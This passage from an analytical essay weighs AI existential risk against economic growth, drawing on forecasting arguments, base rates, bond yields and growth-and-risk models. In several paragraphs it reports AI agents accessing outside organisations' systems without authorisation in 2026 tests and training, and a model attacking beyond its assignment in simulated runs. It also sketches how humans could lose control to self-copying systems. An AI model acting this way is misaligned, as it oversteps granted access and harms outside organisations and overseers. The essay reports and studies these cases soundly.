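Take a vaccine plant where each batch goes through ten steps, and every step can handle 100 batches a week. If AI raises the capacity of nine steps tenfold, the plant still makes 100 batches. If somebody uses AI to shut down one step, it makes none. Now suppose that AI has the same chance of being able to handle each step, whether the aim is to speed it up or to break it, and that the steps are independent:

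| Chance for any one step | Can speed up all ten | Can break at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 10 billion | 65% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 35% | almost certain |
| 99% | 90% | almost certain |

Under these assumptions, AI could be used to do harm long before it could transform production. Jones gives the example of a bad actor using an AI that is superhuman at software engineering to hack the financial system or a virology lab. In the San Francisco talk, he compares this with nuclear weapons, which were just about manageable because only two groups needed watching. He fears that advanced AI might give a red button to 8 billion people.

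The table's figures are too pessimistic for any real plant, however. A plant can keep stocks and spare equipment, and its customers may have another supplier. If two independent suppliers each have a 10% chance of failing, the chance that both fail is 1%. People also guard the steps whose loss would do the most harm, so breaking a step may be harder than improving it.

Attackers have weak links too, because an attack on a computer network usually requires several steps in a row and defenders can defeat it by stopping any one of them. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests models on simulated attacks of this kind. In September 2026, according to The Next Web, it reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out an attack outside its assignment in 29% of simulated runs, compared with 6% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, so the figures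 reflect the model's capabilities rather than what a customer could get from it.

If an attack of this kind had ten equally difficult steps, raising the model's reliability at each step from about 75% to 88% would raise the attack's chance of success from 6% to 29%. A fairly modest improvement at each step can thus turn a rare success into a common one. The same arithmetic makes the benefits of AI arrive late and then quickly, so whether the benefits or the dangers come first depends on how short and how well protected each chain of steps is.

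An existential catastrophe requires many more steps than ordinary sabotage. People can repair the losses from a failed bank or an idle factory. To threaten humanity's future, the damage would have to spread and outlast every attempt at recovery, as the damage from an engineered pandemic conceivably might. Jones's asymmetry is therefore a strong reason to expect *some* serious harms before large economic gains, but a much weaker guide to the chance of an existential catastrophe.

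### The case that AI is a normal technology

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case against expecting AI's dangers to outrun the economy. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world a great deal but took decades to do so. They distinguish between improving AI methods, turning those methods into useful products, and getting people and organisations to adopt the products. They argue that each stage takes time, especially where mistakes can kill people.

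They apply the same reasoning to harm. A capable model has no power over the world until somebody gives it access to accounts, machines or money, and organisations can limit, monitor and revoke that access. They also doubt that developers can prevent misuse by making the model itself safe, because a model often lacks the information to determine what its output is for. An email asking someone to click a link might be marketing or fraud. A mail filter or a browser is in a better position to block the fraud. Defenders can also use AI to find flaws in their software before attackers do.

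Kapoor has kept to this view as models have improved. Newsroom America reports that he welcomed METR's more creative tests in November 2026 and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended ones.

Narayanan and Kapoor are persuasive about harms that depend on wide adoption, such as an AI system mismanaging a hospital, because the hospital would have to install the system first. But a criminal can use AI against the hospital without its approval, while the hospital must approve, buy and install any new defence. The slow adoption they describe could therefore hold back defenders more than attackers. Defenders do have some advantages, since they can share one repair with everyone who uses the same software and can often see the flaw before an attacker does. Which side gains more probably differs between fields, because updating a browser is quicker than vaccinating a population.

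In several incidents in 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI and Anthropic accessed the systems of outside organisations without authorisation. These incidents count against the assumption that harm has to wait for adoption, because the agents were running in the companies' own tests and training, and some of the models were not on sale. They also support Jones on how early harm can begin, since they do not show up in the productivity figures. But the agents could act only because they had tools and a route to other networks, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that much still depends on access. People discovered and contained the intrusions, and the companies paused some of their work. The incidents provide little evidence about whether containment would work against a more capable system, or against a person using one deliberately.

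### GDP as a warning sign

GDP measures the output of the whole economy, while the danger from AI depends on the most harmful thing the best available system can do, or help someone do, before others stop it. The two need not move together. GDP may even rise if firms respond to new threats by buying more security software.

Ordinary growth would be reassuring only if growth were likely to speed up when the danger was rising. Suppose, with invented numbers, that growth has a 95% chance of looking ordinary if the danger is not rising and an 85% chance if it is. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that the danger was rising should, after another year of 2% growth, lower that estimate only to about 47% (0.85 ÷ 1.80).

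Growth of 10% a year would be far more informative, because it would mean AI had got past most of the weak links, including much physical work and perhaps much of research. But by then a system able to break a single link might have existed for years. Better early evidence would come from how reliably models complete whole attacks in simulation, how fast defenders repair the flaws that models find, and how much AI speeds up research at the companies that build it. Anthropic has redacted much of the evidence about how much AI speeds up research.

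## How can the risk be estimated if the recent past is a poor guide?

Tests of AI models can show that a danger is growing, but they don't give a probability of existential catastrophe. Cowen doubts that anybody can estimate one. If his view of history is right, the task is harder, because people who have known only calm can't learn from their own lives how often radical change ends in disaster. Others have tried anyway, using much older history and bond prices.

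### Radical agnosticism

Cowen thinks every specific scenario for AI is improbable, because nobody foresaw where fire, printing or fossil fuels would lead. He also distrusts long discussions of the future, because he thinks destruction is easier to describe than creation and that arguing creates an "illusion of predictability".

Arithmetic supports him up to a point. Suppose a forecast of doom needs nine things to happen in turn, and each has a 90% chance given the ones before it. The chance of all nine is 39% (0.9⁹). If each step has an 80% chance, the total falls to 13%. A reader who finds every step convincing can easily be far too confident in the conclusion.

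Aschenbrenner replies that Cowen has been wrong about unpredictability before. In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run a large grant-making foundation, argued that AGI could come soon. Cowen answered that such forecasts made his head hurt and, in Aschenbrenner's paraphrase, that nobody could ever predict such a thing. AI then improved quickly, and many who had expected this were also worried about controlling it. Their record is evidence against the claim that nobody can foresee anything. But it is easier to forecast what a machine will be able to do than what a society will do with it. For example, someone in 1450 could have foreseen cheap books without foreseeing the Wars of Religion.

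### The safe uncertainty fallacy

Scott Alexander wrote a harsher reply on Astral Codex Ten, *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to argue that a situation will turn out fine because nobody has any idea how it will turn out. He says he had trouble finding a stronger version of Cowen's case, so he reconstructs it in three ways and rejects them all.

Cowen might be relying on the low base rate of things that kill all of humanity. On this view, it would take a strong argument to show that extinction is likely, and nobody has one when so much is uncertain. Alexander imagines astronomers spotting an alien starship a hundred miles long heading for Earth. This has never happened, so it has no base rate, but it would be strange to conclude that the ship is harmless.

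Cowen might instead be counting outcomes, so that if AI could turn out in a hundred ways and only one of them is extinction, the risk is 1%. The same method could be applied to the aliens, who might be scientists, missionaries or traders, or might have died long ago. But anyone can halve the estimate by thinking of another hundred harmless possibilities, so counting scenarios doesn't show how likely they are.

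The remaining way to interpret the argument is that people should treat a risk as zero until someone proves it exists. Alexander compares this with early 2020, when doctors said there was no evidence that the new coronavirus could spread between people. Nobody had yet studied the question, and the virus turned out to spread very easily.

Alexander estimates a 33% chance that AI causes human extinction, and he asks what probability Cowen means by a "distant possibility". He also holds that someone who knows nothing about a statement should give it 50%, and that any other figure needs a reason. That rule has the same weakness as counting scenarios. Someone following it would give 50% to both "AI kills everyone by 2040" and "AI kills everyone by 2100", which cannot both be right unless there is no risk in the sixty years between.

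Alexander is a little unfair to Cowen, who never quite says that things will be fine. Cowen says that people should go ahead, largely because he thinks the calm is ending anyway, and Alexander barely discusses that argument. Alexander's criticism is fair for the passage where Cowen plays down extinction because every possible future is distant. One of those futures will happen, so distance is no reason to ignore any of them.

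### Is disaster one scenario or many?

Mowshowitz objects to Cowen's idea of a scenario. Any one detailed story, such as a particular system building a particular virus, is bound to be unlikely, but "humans lose control of the future" covers a great many such stories. If there were 200 mutually exclusive routes to that result, each with a 0.2% chance, its total probability would be 40%.

Mowshowitz thinks the class of bad outcomes is that broad. If people build systems that have goals, can copy themselves, and are faster and more intelligent than humans, he expects control to pass to those systems by default, whatever the details. He compares this with fire. Nobody could have predicted the course of human history from the use of fire, but an observer might have guessed that humans would harness more of nature and destroy much of what other animals need. In his reading of the Prometheus myth,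 the Greek gods withheld fire from humans to avoid being displaced.

This exposes a gap in Cowen's argument, because a group of outcomes can be likely even when each one is unlikely. It doesn't show that the bad group is the larger one, since "people muddle through" also covers many stories. Mowshowitz argues that most possible minds, and most possible arrangements of matter, would be worthless by human standards. But engineers train a mind on human writing and reject versions that behave badly, rather than picking one at random, so the share of possible minds that would be dangerous is poor evidence about the chance of building one.

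### Choosing a reference class

Alexander illustrates the trouble with historical base rates by giving two that conflict. Humans have made about a hundred major inventions since agriculture, and none killed humanity, so he puts that rate at about 0%. A more intelligent human species has also arisen from an earlier one about a dozen times, as *Homo erectus* did from *Homo habilis*. By his account the newcomer wiped out its predecessor every time, which makes that rate about 100%.

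A rule devised by the eighteenth-century mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives less extreme figures. If k of n past cases ended in disaster, then

chance of disaster in the next case = (k + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

The rule follows from treating every possible rate of disaster, from 0 to 100%, as equally likely before looking at any cases. With no cases, it gives a probability of one half, and each new case moves the estimate towards the observed rate.

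| Reference class | Cases | Disasters | Chance for the next case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major inventions | 100 | 0 | 1% |
| Arrivals of a more intelligent species | 12 | 12 | 93% |
| Both of these together | 112 | 12 | 11% |
| Fire, printing and fossil fuels | 3 | 0 | 20% |

The last row contains Cowen's own comparisons. Its 20% mostly reflects the rule's starting point of one half, so it isn't a serious estimate, but it does show how little reassurance three successes can give. Someone who thinks AI is too radical to compare with ordinary inventions has to give up most of the hundred cases that make the record look good.

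Both lists have flaws. The count of inventions that killed everyone was bound to be zero, because no historian would have survived to record one. Fossils rarely show whether a newer human species exterminated the older one, took its food or evolved from it.

Better lists would not settle the matter, however, because the two records are compatible: inventions have not killed humanity, and earlier human species have disappeared. The two classes lead to different estimates only for an invention that may become more intelligent than its inventors, and no past case fits that description. Adding another hundred harmless inventions would cut the first figure from 1% to 0.5%, but it would not make AI any more similar to past inventions.

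Someone unsure which class is right can mix them. If w is the weight on the comparison with a new species,

chance of disaster = w × 93% + (1 − w) × 1%

A weight of about 4% gives Aschenbrenner's estimate of 5%, and a weight of about 35% gives Alexander's 33%. Neither reached his estimate this way, and Aschenbrenner's covers only twenty years. But the calculation suggests that much of the disagreement about risk could come from disagreement about how closely AI resembles a new species.

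People need a causal argument to defend the weight they give each precedent. New human species had aims of their own, multiplied without anyone's permission and needed the same land and food as their predecessors. Inventions did nothing until people used them, and their failures usually left survivors who could correct them. So it matters whether AI systems pursue aims that nobody gave them, whether they can spread by themselves and whether people can stop them. Experiments and incidents can provide evidence on these questions. When AI agents broke into outside organisations' computers without authorisation in 2026, they acted less like the printing press than Cowen's comparison suggests. But people still contained them, which fits the record of inventions better.

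These are the technical questions that Cowen would like to avoid by reasoning from history. His historical comparison depends on the answers too.

### What 200,000 years of survival rule out

Humanity's survival so far puts a firm limit on the risk of extinction from natural causes. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, estimated how high the yearly risk could be, including from asteroids, volcanic eruptions and hazards nobody has identified. They asked which levels of risk would make such a long survival hard to believe, rather than adding up the hazards one by one.

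If the yearly risk is a constant μ, then

chance of surviving t years = e^(−μt)

Modern humans have existed for at least 200,000 years. At a yearly risk of 1 in 87,000, a species would have only a 10% chance of lasting that long. At 1 in 14,000, its chance would be about one in a million. The limits become tighter for anyone willing to start the clock earlier:

| Start of the record | Years survived | Yearly risk giving a 1 in 10 chance of surviving | Yearly risk giving a 1 in a million chance |
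|---|---|---|---|
| Modern humans, older fossil date | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Modern humans, newer fossil find | 315,000 | 1 in 140,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 260,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that the natural risk is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 a year and probably below 1 in 87,000. A risk of 1 in 87,000 a year comes to about 0.02% over twenty years. Aschenbrenner's estimate of 5% for AI is more than 200 times as high, so if he is even roughly right, AI is far more dangerous than all natural hazards combined.

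Survivorship bias could make humanity's long record misleading. Only a species that has lasted long enough to develop science can study its own record, so scientists might find a long one even if the danger had been high and their ancestors merely lucky. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this with several models of how long a species needs to become capable of science. In the simplest, where the ability arrives by chance in a single step, correcting for the bias less than doubles the limits on extinction risk. In a very dangerous world, the few species to reach science would mostly have done so early, so they would look back on a shorter record than humans do. The bias becomes severe only if science takes a nearly fixed time to develop, which they consider implausible. Their limits also agree with the rates at which other mammals go extinct.

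None of this applies to new technologies, because the method assumes that the risk has stayed constant or fallen, and early humans did not live with nuclear weapons, engineered viruses or AI. The same 1 in 10 standard, applied to the 81 years since 1945, would rule out only yearly risks from nuclear weapons above about 2.8%. For AI, the four years since ChatGPT would rule out only yearly risks above about 44%, which were already implausible.

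Cowen writes that the longer the historical perspective people take, the more obvious it becomes that they should go ahead with AI. But most of that history is about surviving nature, and humans have had the means to destroy themselves for less than a lifetime.

### Why growth and extinction should both raise interest rates

Investors bet money on the future, so market prices might contain a forecast that no expert could make alone. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) propose looking at long-term real interest rates, the interest lenders earn after inflation.

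People save so that they will have more to spend later. Someone who expects to be ten times richer in twenty years has little reason to save now and might prefer to borrow. Someone who expects to be dead in twenty years has little reason to save either. In both cases lenders become scarce, and borrowers have to offer them more. In the simplest models,

real interest rate ≈ ρ + δ + γ × g

- ρ (rho) is impatience, the extra return people want just for waiting.
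- δ (delta) is the hazard rate, the yearly probability of extinction.
- g is the expected growth rate of consumption.
- γ (gamma) measures how quickly extra spending loses its value as people get richer.

If γ is 1, ordinary growth of 2% a year adds two percentage points to the interest rate. Chow and colleagues define a good transformation by AI as growth of more than 30% a year, which would add more than 30 percentage points. If investors confidently expected such growth soon, the effect on bond yields would be obvious.

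Extinction is much harder to see, because even an alarming risk is small when spread over many years:

| Chance of extinction within 20 years | Addition to the real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.26 points |
| 10% | 0.53 points |
| 33% | 2.0 points |
| 50% | 3.5 points |

If every investor in the world agreed with Aschenbrenner, real interest rates would be about a quarter of a percentage point higher, which is well within their normal fluctuations.

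Chow and colleagues tested the theory's claim about growth using inflation-linked government bonds, whose payments rise with prices, from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. Higher real rates tended to come before faster growth, although the observations overlap and so provide less evidence than the same number of independent observations would. Survey data from 89 countries gave similar results. Chow and colleagues consider share prices a worse guide than real rates. Fast growth would raise profits, but the higher interest rates that come with it would make future profits worth less today, and fear of extinction would push share prices down.

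### What interest rates show now

In the blog post that became this paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They inferred that either transformative AI was unlikely for decades or investors were badly wrong about it.

Real rates have since risen substantially. Yields on 30-year inflation-linked US government bonds rose from −0.6% at the end of 2021 (Richter, *30-Year Treasury Yield still 5.06%, 30-Year TIPS Yield Highest since 2010 Reintroduction*, 2026) to 3.19% by 23 November 2026 (*US-Anleihen*, 2026). The 10-year real yield was 2.78%, about a percentage point higher than a year earlier but still well below its record of 4.41%, set in January 2000.

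Hardly anyone thinks a growing expectation of extinction or explosive growth explains the whole rise in the 30-year yield. If it did, the formula would imply that investors now see roughly a two in three chance of one or the other within thirty years. There are more ordinary explanations. Richter points to the Federal Reserve, which bought large amounts of inflation-linked bonds during the pandemic and then stopped, and to investors' worries about new government debt. By November investors also expected the Federal Reserve to raise its own rate in December.

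AI does contribute to rising bond yields, but through borrowing. Mint's *Inflation isn’t causing the bond selloff. Blame this instead* (2026) reports that companies issued nearly $1.7 trillion of debt in the first eight months of 2026, 27% more than a year earlier, and that those borrowing to pay for AI compete with the government for lenders. Reuters columnist Mike Dolan also suggests that bond investors may be reacting to AI spending plans. In a newspaper column, Cowen himself predicted that an AI boom would raise real rates because it would need so much capital. These explanations require investors only to expect heavy spending on data centres, not to have any view about extinction or 30% growth. Kirchner adds in *What's not to like about rising bond yields?* that Halperin might still think the increase is too small to indicate a transformation of the economy.

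In *Pricing Transformative AI*, the MIT economists Andrews and Farboodi (2025) tried to isolate the effect of AI by measuring how bond yields moved when companies released new models. Across 15 releases in 2023 and 2024, long-term American yields fell by an average of more than 0.12 percentage points around the release date, and they were still lower three weeks later. In the economists' simplest model, the average release made investors cut their estimate of the yearly probability of extinction or limitless abundance by 0.13 percentage points, or lower their growth forecasts. Taken literally, fifteen such cuts add up to 2 percentage points a year, which is as much as all of normal American growth if γ is 1. Other news may have pushed expectations back up between releases, but it seems more likely that the model leaves something out.

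Andrews and Farboodi's updated study, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2026), extended the list to 30 releases and found that yields fell mainly around those that were good news about AI progress, judged by a crowdsourced forecast. This makes the result harder to explain, because standard theory predicts that such news should raise yields. The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* offers a different reading, that investors expect growth from AI to improve the government's finances and so make its bonds safer.

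The theory may also be wrong about which way interest rates will move. People who are unsure how AI will affect them may save more as a precaution, which lowers rates. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes from a paper by Caleb Maresca of New York University, who models an economy in which AI can automate most human labour. In the model, growth rises from 2% to 11% a year, yet the interest rate on safe loans falls to near zero.

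Even a perfect version of the test could not measure existential risk by itself. Andrews and Farboodi show that "doom" and "bliss" have the same effect on asset prices in their model. A bond that pays out in 2050 is worthless to someone who is dead by then, and nearly worthless to someone who can have anything for free. If investors became certain that one of the two was coming, no one could tell from bond prices which it was. Present rates are therefore modest evidence that investors as a group do not confidently expect either one soon, and almost no evidence about whether the risk of extinction is 0.1% or 5%.

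### Cowen's challenge to the worriers

Cowen proposes a more personal market test by asking worriers to bet on their forecasts. In Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), he recommends put options far "out of the money". A put gives its owner the right to sell shares at a fixed price. If that price is far below today's, the option is cheap and pays off only in a crash. Cowen suggests spending $5,000 or $10,000 a year on such puts as insurance and keeping the rest of one's money in shares.

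Cowen was answering the journalist Tom Chivers, who had said that betting against shares would be a terrible idea because he expects AI to boost the economy enormously, and that the bet would be pointless in the unlikely case where AI kills everyone. Cowen's combination of puts and shares addresses the first objection. He answers the second by saying that in many of the bad scenarios a visible disaster would come first, and the owner could still sell the puts then and spend the money.

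Whether the puts are worth buying depends on how high the buyer thinks the risk is. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a put returns fifty times its price in a crash, and that half of all AI catastrophes would begin with a crash early enough for the buyer to use the money. A 5% risk over twenty years is about a quarter of a percent a year. Half of that, multiplied by fifty, adds about 6 cents to the expected return on each dollar spent, which is unlikely to change anyone's decision. A 33% risk over the same period adds about 50 cents, which makes Cowen's advice hard to dismiss. The advice is also better for anyone who expects smaller AI disasters along the way, as many people worried about AI do.

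Strange Loop Canon's *betting on ai risk* describes two common answers to the challenge that people worried about AI should bet on their beliefs. One is that they did, by buying Nvidia, and got rich. Cowen dismisses this because shares usually earn a normal return even for people who bought them for the wrong reasons. The other is that markets will never price an event that nobody can foresee. Cowen responds that if the market underprices disaster, put options are a bargain.

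That dismissal does not apply to every bullish bet. Yglesias knows people worried about AI safety who recommend call options far out of the money on index funds. These expire worthless unless the whole market soars, so buyers lose their money if they are wrong. Buying them shows a sincere belief that AI will transform the economy, which Yglesias considers the main point for an investor. He thinks that, in financial terms, the opposite of the safety position is the belief that AI is a bubble. But someone who expects a wonderful future would buy the same options, and Yglesias admits it is a little embarrassing that the worriers' view looks so much like optimism.

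Cowen suspects that people who worry about AI don't buy put options because deep down they don't believe it will be so bad. He may be right about some of them, but many homeowners who believe earthquakes are a risk have never insured against one. Cowen's challenge to buy puts tests whether the worriers are sincere, but their sincerity doesn't affect how dangerous AI is. He also can't easily treat calm markets as evidence of safety, because if nobody can foresee the long-run effects of a radical technology, investors can't either.

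## Is a world without advanced AI a safe comparison?

A world that gave up advanced AI would keep its nuclear weapons, virology laboratories and coal plants, so this baseline also carries some existential risk. *Safe Stasis Fallacy*, a post on a forum about progress, treats the choice between stasis and progress as a trade-off between risks, and adds that someone can accept this and still want to shut AI down. The comparison depends on how large the remaining risks are, how long they would last and whether faster progress would end them.

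### The risks that would remain

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord gave the best-known estimates of existential risk in *The Precipice* (2020). He put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a hundred years at about one in six, with AI contributing the largest share. He gave nuclear war and climate change low odds because he thinks some people would probably survive even a nuclear winter, in places like New Zealand, and could eventually rebuild.

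In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on the same subject with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with an excellent record at predicting events a year or two ahead. It published the results in 2023. Extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left.

| Cause | Ord: existential catastrophe within 100 years | Experts: extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 |
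|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.55% | 0.07% |
| Engineered pandemic | 3.3% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Climate change | 0.1% | not asked | not asked |
| AI | 10% | 3% | 0.38% |
| All causes | 17% | 6% | 1% |

The columns aren't strictly comparable, since Ord also counts disasters that some people survive but that permanently destroy humanity's potential. But the two tournament groups answered identical questions, and their estimates for engineered pandemics differed by a factor of 100. They argued for months, with prizes for persuasive reasoning, and the gap hardly narrowed. The superforecasters thought it would be extremely difficult to kill everyone. The experts knew more about the weapons, but people who already worry about a danger are more likely to make a career of studying it. There are no past human extinctions to check either group's forecasts against, so I don't think anyone can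 dismiss either set of figures.

The groups were much closer on smaller disasters. Nearly everyone agreed that a world without AI could suffer terribly, and they disagreed mostly about whether humanity could go extinct in it. For a nuclear catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, the experts put the probability at 8% and the superforecasters at 4%.

Ord revisited his estimates in a 2024 talk. He thought the risk from climate change had fallen, because the worst emissions paths had become less likely, and that the risk from nuclear war had risen with the invasion of Ukraine and the prospect of a new arms race.

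He also gives odds of 1 in 30 for dangers nobody has foreseen and 1 in 50 for other man-made ones. Without AI, his remaining man-made risks come to about 9% a century, or 0.09% a year. That is an average, and today's risk could be well below it. Philip Trammell, an economist who works on existential risk, made this point in the discussion under Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2019 forum post *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*. Trammell wrote that most of Ord's total comes from technologies Ord expects later in the century. He supposed, for illustration, that the current risk is 1% a century, mostly from existing nuclear stockpiles and an unstable climate. Halting all growth might then lower it only to 0.8%, because the stockpiles would still be there.

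### Stuck at a dangerous level

The philosopher William MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that stagnation could leave humanity at a level of technology where it can't safely stay. He compares humanity to a climber on a cliff without a rope, who will tire and fall if she stops and is safe only at the top. If technology had stopped in the 1920s, people would have kept burning fossil fuels, without solar panels or nuclear power to replace them. If it stopped soon, people might be able to engineer a plague but not to detect and contain one.

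Stagnation might also arrive without anybody choosing it. Jones showed how in *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022), a model of a world where families have too few children to replace themselves. Each year fewer people look for new ideas, so the stock of ideas approaches a ceiling. With the values that Jones and Tonetti use for research, under which each doubling of the stock makes further progress eight times as hard,

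ceiling ÷ present stock = (1 + 3 × growth rate of ideas ÷ rate of population decline)^(1/3)

Suppose the stock of ideas now grows by 1% a year and the population starts to shrink by 1% a year. The stock of ideas could then never exceed the cube root of 4, or about 1.59, times its present size. All future discoveries would amount to roughly 46 years of progress at today's pace. AI systems that do research could remove this limit, so a world that rejected them would be more likely to stagnate.

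MacAskill's argument is strongest if the protective technology would have come later, and if people stuck at one level of technology could do little to protect themselves. I doubt the second condition. Governments can dismantle warheads, inspect laboratories and stockpile vaccines without inventing anything. If the hazard stayed at 0.1% a year, humanity would have a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years and almost none of lasting ten thousand. If work with existing tools made each year's hazard 1% lower than the last, the hazards of all future years would add up to 0.1, and humanity would have a 90% chance of never suffering the catastrophe.

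### Fewer years at each level

Aschenbrenner, who finds a 5% risk from AI "scary high", has also done more than almost anyone to develop the case against slowing technology down. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Aschenbrenner, 2019) models an economy that divides its workers and scientists between consumption and safety. Trammell supervised the work and later became its co-author. They simplified the model in 2024 and revised it again in December 2025, when Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution, called it "self-recommending". It is the most careful version so far of Cowen's claim that stagnation is not a safe baseline for comparison.

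Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, start from the relation between the hazard rate and survival:

chance of never suffering the catastrophe = e^(−X)

X is the cumulative risk, the hazard rate summed over all future years. If the hazard levels off above zero, X grows without limit and the catastrophe is certain to happen eventually. Long-term survival therefore requires the hazard to fall towards zero fast enough for X to stay finite.

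They then suppose that the hazard depends only on the level of technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this *state risk*, because it lasts for as long as the world stays in a given state. Holding nuclear weapons is an example. X can then be added up by level instead of by year:

X = sum over all levels of (hazard at that level × years spent there)

Faster progress shortens the time a society spends at each level without changing the annual hazard there. Suppose a society must spend 40 years at a level with an annual hazard of 0.2% and then 60 years at one with an annual hazard of 0.1%, after which it is safe. The total hazard, X, is 0.08 + 0.06 = 0.14, which gives the society an 87% chance of reaching safety. At twice the speed, X is 0.07 and the chance is 93%.

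People living through the acceleration might easily think it a mistake, because they would reach more dangerous levels of technology sooner and see the yearly risk of catastrophe rise. In slides from January 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that someone who cares mainly about the near future could have good reason to slow technology down. Their result concerns the chance of ever suffering a catastrophe.

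They apply the same reasoning to going backwards. If a disaster returned the world to its state in 1924, the hazard might drop sharply, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the past century again. Repeating this enough times would presumably end in catastrophe.

This result assumes that all technology speeds up together. If safety improves at a pace that doesn't depend on other technology, faster technological growth can be fatal. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which the hazard is the level of technology multiplied by a safety factor that falls as (1 + t)^(−2), where t is time. If technology grows as (1 + t)^0.5, X is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14%. If it grows as (1 + t)^1.5, X is infinite and survival is impossible. Treaties, inspection agencies and trust between rival governments may well develop at such an independent pace.

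### Why richer societies might buy more safety

The argument so far doesn't explain why advanced technology should ever become safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think existential risk may follow the Kuznets curve from environmental economics, in which pollution rises as a poor country industrialises and falls once people are rich enough to pay for clean air.

In their model a planner decides how much of its potential consumption society gives up for safety:

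consumption = A × x

hazard = δ̄ × A^α × x^β

- A is the level of technology, measured by the most that people could consume.
- x is the share of this that they do consume. The rest goes on safety, or is lost to bans on dangerous products.
- δ̄ sets the scale of the danger.
- α is how strongly technology raises the hazard, and β is how strongly restraint lowers it.

The simulation uses α = 1 and β = 2. If technology doubles and people consume the whole gain, the hazard doubles. If they keep consumption where it was, x falls by half and the hazard is multiplied by 2 × ¼, which halves it.

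A poor society chooses consumption over safety. As it gets richer, extra consumption is worth less and a longer future is worth more, so at some point the planner starts giving up some consumption for safety. How fast this happens depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value and also appears in the formula for interest rates. At γ = 1.5, the model's value, doubling someone's consumption cuts the value of another dollar to about 35% of what it was. When γ is above 1, the hazard falls fast enough to give humanity a chance of surviving indefinitely, but when γ is 1 or below, catastrophe is certain eventually.

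Trammell and Aschenbrenner set the present hazard in their simulation at 0.1% a year, a figure from Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of the economics of climate change. The simulated hazard climbs to nearly 0.18% around 2049 and then declines. Humanity's chance of surviving from now on is about 65% in the simulation, even though an ideal planner makes every decision. They chose some of the values to make the curve easy to see, so neither the 65% nor the date of the peak is a forecast.

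The decline is also very slow. With these values, the hazard eventually falls by 0.4% a year and takes about 170 years to halve. Two centuries after the peak, people would consume less than a tenth of what their technology allowed, though they would still be about four times as rich as at the peak. By comparison, Ord estimates that the world spent about $100 million specifically on reducing existential risk in 2020, roughly a millionth of its output. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this figure greatly understates the sacrifice because it leaves out the cost of regulation and of safety work done for other reasons. Even so, the model requires future governments to behave very differently from present ones.

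The philosopher David Thorstad objected to the earlier version of the curve. According to a *Summary* of his paper, he thinks that new technology drives the worst risks, whereas the earlier model tied risk to consumption. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe the 2024 model avoids this problem because technology itself raises the hazard in it. That seems right, but the model still assumes that society can escape any danger by consuming less. It is easier to see how that works for carbon emissions than for a discovery that anyone can download.

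### When speed itself is dangerous

*Transition risk* comes from making a change rather than from living with the result. Before the first nuclear test, for example, physicists considered whether it might ignite the atmosphere, a danger they would face only once. The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn that may contain a black one, which destroys whoever draws it. Drawing faster means reaching any black ball sooner, but it doesn't change the chance that the urn contains one.

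If all risk were like this, stopping for good would be the safest choice, because people would never draw the remaining balls. A society that intends to draw them all needs to know whether drawing faster makes each draw more dangerous. Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the yearly transition hazard rise with speed to the power ζ (zeta). Going faster also shortens the time it takes to draw all the balls, so the total hazard over that time varies with speed to the power ζ − 1. At ζ = 1, speed doesn't affect the total. Above 1, experiments are more dangerous when people run many at once, perhaps because nobody has time to learn from one before starting the next, so going faster increases the total.

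In a hypothetical example, a society has a range of technologies still to develop. At its present speed, it would accumulate 0.30 of state risk and 0.03 of transition risk, and ζ is 2.

| Speed | State risk | Transition risk | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the present speed | 0.60 | 0.015 | 54% |
| Present speed | 0.30 | 0.03 | 72% |
| 3 times | 0.10 | 0.09 | 83% |
| 10 times | 0.03 | 0.30 | 72% |
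| 20 times | 0.015 | 0.60 | 54% |

The safest speed is a little over three times the present one, and going ten times as fast is no safer than keeping the present speed. The main addition in the latest version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) is the conclusion that the safest growth rate is "typically positive and may easily be high". According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, the safest rate is above zero whenever there is any state risk.

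A positive rate can still be slow. If the transition risk in the example were 0.30 at the present speed, the present speed would already be the safest. If it were 1.2, the society should go half as fast. 2PM's claim to executives that risk is "outrun" does not follow from the model. Neither does the suggestion at the end of Faster, please!'s *AI acceleration*, a newsletter post about the 2024 version, that slowing AI may be the biggest risk of all. The model's creators say that it is no argument against regulating dangerous technology. In the model, growth makes people safer largely by leading to strict regulation sooner.

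Trammell and Aschenbrenner do find that good policy makes haste less dangerous. Once the planner has begun to pay for safety, a brief acceleration lowers cumulative risk as long as

ζ < 1 + β ÷ (γ − 1)

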